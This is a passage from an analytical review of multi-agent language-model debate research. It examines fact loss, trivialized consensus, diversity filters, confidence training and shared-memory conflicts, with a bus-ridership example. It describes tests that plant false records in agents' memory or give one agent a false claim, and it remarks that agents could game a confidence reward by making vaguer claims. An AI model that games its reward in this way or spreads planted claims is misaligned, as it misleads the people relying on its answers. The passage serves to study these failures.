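| Llama, shared draft | 59.7 → 57.5 | 60.8 → 56.7 | 61.2 → 57.8 |
| Qwen, voting | 42.9 → 39.2 | 40.2 → 39.4 | 42.3 → 38.1 |
| Qwen, shared draft | 43.6 → 41.2 | 41.9 → 39.5 | 39.7 → 35.7 |

With voting, DRIFTPolicy reduced Llama's loss from 4.65 to 3.13 percentage points. Qwen's loss was also smaller with DRIFTPolicy, at 0.80 points instead of 3.66, but mainly because its accuracy started lower, before the remedy could have any effect. Its final accuracy was almost the same with or without DRIFTPolicy. (The paper prints 0.80 as 0.08, which doesn't match its own accuracies and seems to be the source of its claim of a gain of up to 3.6 points.) When the agents edited a shared draft, Llama lost more accuracy with either remedy than without one, and neither clearly helped Qwen.

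Accuracy fell between rounds one and seven in all twelve cases, so stopping after the first round would have given better accuracy with far less computation. These results also cover only multiple-choice questions, not the writing tasks where drift was most common.

### Scoring how the agents change their minds

A program can also monitor the agents' positions instead of their joint answer. Pitre and colleagues did this in their study of debates on city planning and politics, where there is no answer key. In each round, every agent rates its agreement with a statement from −2 to 2, and a judging model scores the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1. Four process measures use these numbers:

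- Engagement is the average size of the agents' changes of position, with each change multiplied by its reasoning score.
- Responsiveness reflects how often agents move towards the others' previous average position, again weighted by reasoning.
- Influence asymmetry is 0 if all agents draw the others towards them equally and 1 if a single agent has all the influence.
- Balance is high if the agents converge gradually and low if they agree all at once or keep moving together and apart.

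Balance has the most complicated formula:

Balance = (1 − C_max / C_total) × (1 − V / (T − 2))

Here C_total is how much the spread of positions shrinks over the whole debate, C_max is the largest shrinkage in one round, V is the number of switches between converging and diverging, and T is the number of rounds.

To check the measures against human judgment, annotators compared 60 pairs of debates on each subject and chose the debate in each pair that had better deliberation. The average of the process measures matched their choice in 70% to 75% of pairs, depending on the subject and model. A judging model's overall score matched it in 56% to 63% of pairs, and whether the agents had reached consensus matched it in 51% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

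This match arises partly because annotators had instructions to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are much the same qualities that the measures score. The match doesn't show that the preferred debates produced more useful answers.

Pitre and colleagues also applied the measures to MMLU-Pro. When most agents began with a wrong answer, debates with high process scores ended with the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. But a group that starts wrong can recover only if agents switch answers, and two of the measures give higher scores when they do.

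A debate that trivializes its claims can score very well. Suppose three agents debate the statement "The evening cut was the main cause of the decline." Agent A starts at 2, Agent B at −2 and Agent C at 0. In round two, A and B move to 1 and −1, and by round three all three agents are at 0 and agree that several factors reduced ridership. If the judging model gives every message 0.8 for reasoning, engagement is 0.53, influence asymmetry is 0.05 and balance is 0.5. In the politics debates, average engagement was 0.21 to 0.27 and average balance was 0.12 to 0.20. The bus agents would score higher on both measures even if they had dropped every figure.

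### Stubborn agents and mixed teams

Agents can also keep disagreeing but lose the reasons for their disagreement. *The Deliberative Illusion* tested this in DelibTrace by changing one line of the agents' prompts. In the standard version, agents are instructed to consider other views carefully and change their own only when sufficiently persuaded. Open-minded agents are instructed to revise their views readily, and stubborn agents to keep theirs unless "confronted with overwhelming evidence".

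Telling agents to be stubborn preserved disagreement but hardly any more facts, probably because the instruction applies to an agent's position and not to the evidence for it. A stubborn Agent A could keep demanding the evening buses without mentioning the 110,000 lost trips again, and the council would then know that the agents disagreed but not why.

Another test used teams of mixed models on the news cases. A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents kept 59.8% of the critical facts after three rounds, compared with 35.7% for a team of GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 agents. *The Deliberative Illusion* concludes that diversity among models slows the loss of facts.

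The single-model results given earlier suggest a simpler explanation, that the mixed team beat the GPT-4.1 team mostly because it included two models that tend to keep more facts. On the same news data, fully connected teams scored 32.2% with GPT-4.1, 64.8% with Gemini and 71.5% with Qwen, an average of 56.2%. The mixed team scored only 3.6 points above this average and did worse than the all-Gemini and all-Qwen teams.

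Even the 3.6 points are weak evidence that diversity helps. A fact counts as kept if any agent mentions it, so one or two thorough agents can raise a whole team's score. A mixed team could therefore beat the average even if its agents gained nothing from one another's differences.

### Passing on the answers that disagree most

If six of eight agents give the same answer, each agent reads that answer many times and each exception only once. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called Diversity-Aware Retention that is meant to correct this.

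After each round, a separate language model reads all the answers and the majority vote. It picks the answers that differ most from one another and from the majority, but returns only the ID numbers of the agents that wrote them. The program then passes on those agents' messages word for word. Each agent also sees the last vote and a score for how uncertain the model was about each answer.

In one arithmetic example, two of three agents answer 117 and the third correctly answers 124. An ordinary debate stays with the majority, while the filtered debate moves to 124.

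Accuracy was higher when the filter returned the ID numbers of the messages to keep than when it wrote those messages out. On arithmetic, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.7% with ID numbers, 57.0% with written-out messages, and 63.7% in an ordinary debate. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 79.7% with ID numbers and 74.0% with written-out messages. Nguyen and colleagues blame inconsistent formatting and lost information for the lower scores. Larger models would probably copy more reliably, but the result is still a good reason to pass on evidence unedited.

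The main experiments used four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six tests of arithmetic, logic, knowledge and similar skills. When four agents could all read one another's responses, the method's average accuracy was 1.1 to 2.7 points higher than the next-best method's. The researchers reported the better of two rounds for each debate, which gives debates an advantage over a plain vote.

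It is less clear that keeping disagreement caused the improvement. With the 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary debate scored 46.3% on arithmetic, a filter that kept *similar* answers scored 73.0%, and the full method scored 79.7%. On formal logic, the scores were 38.6%, 42.3% and 43.4%. Keeping similar answers, which is the opposite rule, therefore produced most of the gain on both tests. The full method's filter also removed little in some cases, keeping an average of 68% to 94% of the messages in four-agent debates on these tests.

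For an open question, such a filter might reduce trivialization. "Several factors reduced ridership" contradicts none of the specific explanations, so it should be among the first answers the filter removes. But the filter doesn't test for relevance, and it might keep a message about the meaning of "ridership" because that message is unlike the others. Nguyen and colleagues scored only final answers, so their results don't show whether either effect occurs.

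### Diverse first answers and stated confidence

A filter can't preserve an answer that no agent gave, so Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with more varied answers in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. They also have agents state how confident they are.

They build on a simple mathematical model by Choi and colleagues, in which identical agents treat every answer they read as one more vote. Let pₜ be an agent's probability of giving the right answer in round t. Then:

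E[pₜ | earlier rounds] = pₜ₋₁

E is the expected value. A debate may move an agent towards the right answer or away from it, but on average it does neither, which makes the process a martingale. More varied first answers may give the debate a better start but don't change this rule. If confident agents are right more often and other agents give more weight to confident answers, the rule no longer holds and the expected value of p rises from round to round.

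The program draws ten initial responses and keeps five, chosen to include as many different final answers as possible. The share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this gain comes from drawing ten responses instead of five.

The method can also weaken a correct majority. Suppose eight of the ten answers are A, one is B and one is C. The selected five would include B and C, so A's share would fall from 80% to 60%. On its own, the diverse start beat a majority vote in eight of twelve combinations of model and test and did worse in four, including MMLU with both models.

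For the second change, Zhu and colleagues trained the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use the other models' ratings. They rewarded right answers, high confidence in right answers, and low confidence in wrong ones. With both changes, debate beat a majority vote in all twelve combinations, by 0.2 to 6.2 points.

The training used four of the six tests, and the comparison doesn't include a vote among the trained models' own first answers. The models may therefore have become better at answering as well as at debating. A version trained without the confidence reward scored lower in eleven of the twelve combinations, which is some evidence that confidence itself helps.

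Over 26,624 cases, the natural variation among first answers correlated only very weakly with the gain from debate (0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama), so it accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in that gain.

An agent could state its confidence instead of being vague, for example by writing "110,000 trips, confidence 6 out of 10" rather than "several factors". But on an open question, an agent could raise both parts of its reward by making vaguer claims, as it could with Giovannelli and Kent's strength formula.

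### Keeping contradictions in a shared memory

Agents that work together over a long period need a shared memory, and its records may conflict. Many memory systems choose one record before any agent sees the conflict. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they see all the conflicting records.

DebateGraph breaks conversations into short records, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Maria, lives in, Lisbon". It also stores who supplied each record and when, along with a trust rating. Two records conflict if they give different values where only one can be right. One version passes on only the top-ranked record. The other passes on the whole ranked list with its sources, and three agents debate the question for two rounds before a judge answers.

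For 122 questions about long conversations, the researchers planted a false record that contradicted the true one. They measured answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words an answer shares with the reference. Passing on the whole list raised F1 from 0.116 to 0.456 and reduced the number of questions on which the planted claim succeeded from 22 to 7. The two versions used about the same amount of text.

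The size of the gain depends heavily on the search settings. Khan and colleagues had planned to search at most 40 candidate records per question. At that limit, the search missed about three-quarters of the planted contradictions, and the gain was 0.043 on 100 questions, about half of which had a planted claim. The test that produced the larger gain used a limit of 200 records and only questions with planted claims.

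The single-record version was also a weak baseline. Its ranking favoured newer records, and every false record was dated 30 days after the conversation. In a related test at the lower limit, the ranking's choices scored an F1 of 0.000, which rose to 0.387 when the program ignored dates. Much of the gain therefore probably came from showing agents a true record that the single-record version had hidden. The whole list prevented false answers on 16 questions where the single record had led to them, and these could account for at most 16/122, or 0.13, of the gain. A harder test would compare the list with a good rule for choosing one record.

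All the results come from one model, gpt-oss-120b. On a second set of questions, about Wikipedia articles, the overall gain was 0.032 and could be due to chance. Giving agents the full conversation still worked better, with an F1 of 0.609 on a set of 100 questions, but used about 13 times as much text.

Like localized debate, DebateGraph would miss the surplus in the bus figures, because no two estimates contradict each other. The system also merges values that share at least half their words. If one agent said that the evening cut had reduced ridership by "110,000 trips" and another said "100,000 trips", the program could treat the estimates as duplicates.

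### Evidence ledgers and caveats

*The Deliberative Illusion* proposes, as future work, protecting evidence with shared evidence ledgers, explicit tracking of caveats, and checks before agents reach a consensus. It does not design or test these ideas. The following table is an invented example of a ledger for the bus debate.

| Claim | Source | Caveat | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evening cut cost 110,000 trips | Agent A's file | May include students who stopped attending evening classes | Disputed |
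| The fare rise cost 100,000 trips | Agent B's file | May include evening riders | Disputed |
| Online classes cost 30,000 trips | Agent C's file | Overlap depends on which classes moved | Disputed |
| Ridership fell by 180,000 trips | Town count | Same counting method in both years | Settled |

Every agent would see the ledger in every round. The ledger would track caveats, so an agent that copied a claim into an answer would have to include its caveat or give a reason for leaving it out. Before the agents finished, a program would check that the answer covered each entry or that the ledger explained the omission, so an answer that said only "Several factors reduced ridership" would fail.

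Another DelibTrace experiment gives some reason to keep the evidence available. The researchers gave one agent in each GPT-4.1 group a false claim based on a news article, and gave the others true facts from it. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs, although GPT-4.1 had identified every such claim when it could read the whole article. These results aren't quite comparable, because the prompt with the article asked directly whether the claim was misinformation. The groups also kept only 19.3% of the critical facts. The paper compares this with 46.5% in ordinary debates, but that figure is for ethics cases, and the figure for news is 32.2%.

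Some tested systems already include parts of a ledger. DebateGraph stores sources and replaced records, Giovannelli and Kent's structured debates give each claim a number and a list of what it depends on, and localized debate keeps a list of settled claims. But the tests of these systems measured answers or changes of position, not how many of the agents' original facts reached the final text.

DebateGraph's results also suggest that a ledger should include quotations. Raising the search limit gave agents 76% of the evidence they needed, up from 30%, but F1 rose only from 0.154 to 0.155. Excerpts from the original dialogue contained only 50% of that evidence but produced an F1 of 0.304. Short records may lose the wording that agents need in order to use a fact.

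Keeping the source in view may not be enough either, since Chun and colleagues found that agents lost track of code that was still in their prompts. DelibTrace could test this by comparing groups with a ledger in every prompt, groups with the agents' original fact lists in every prompt, and groups with neither. If the first two kept the same share of critical facts in their final answers, the plain lists would be enough.
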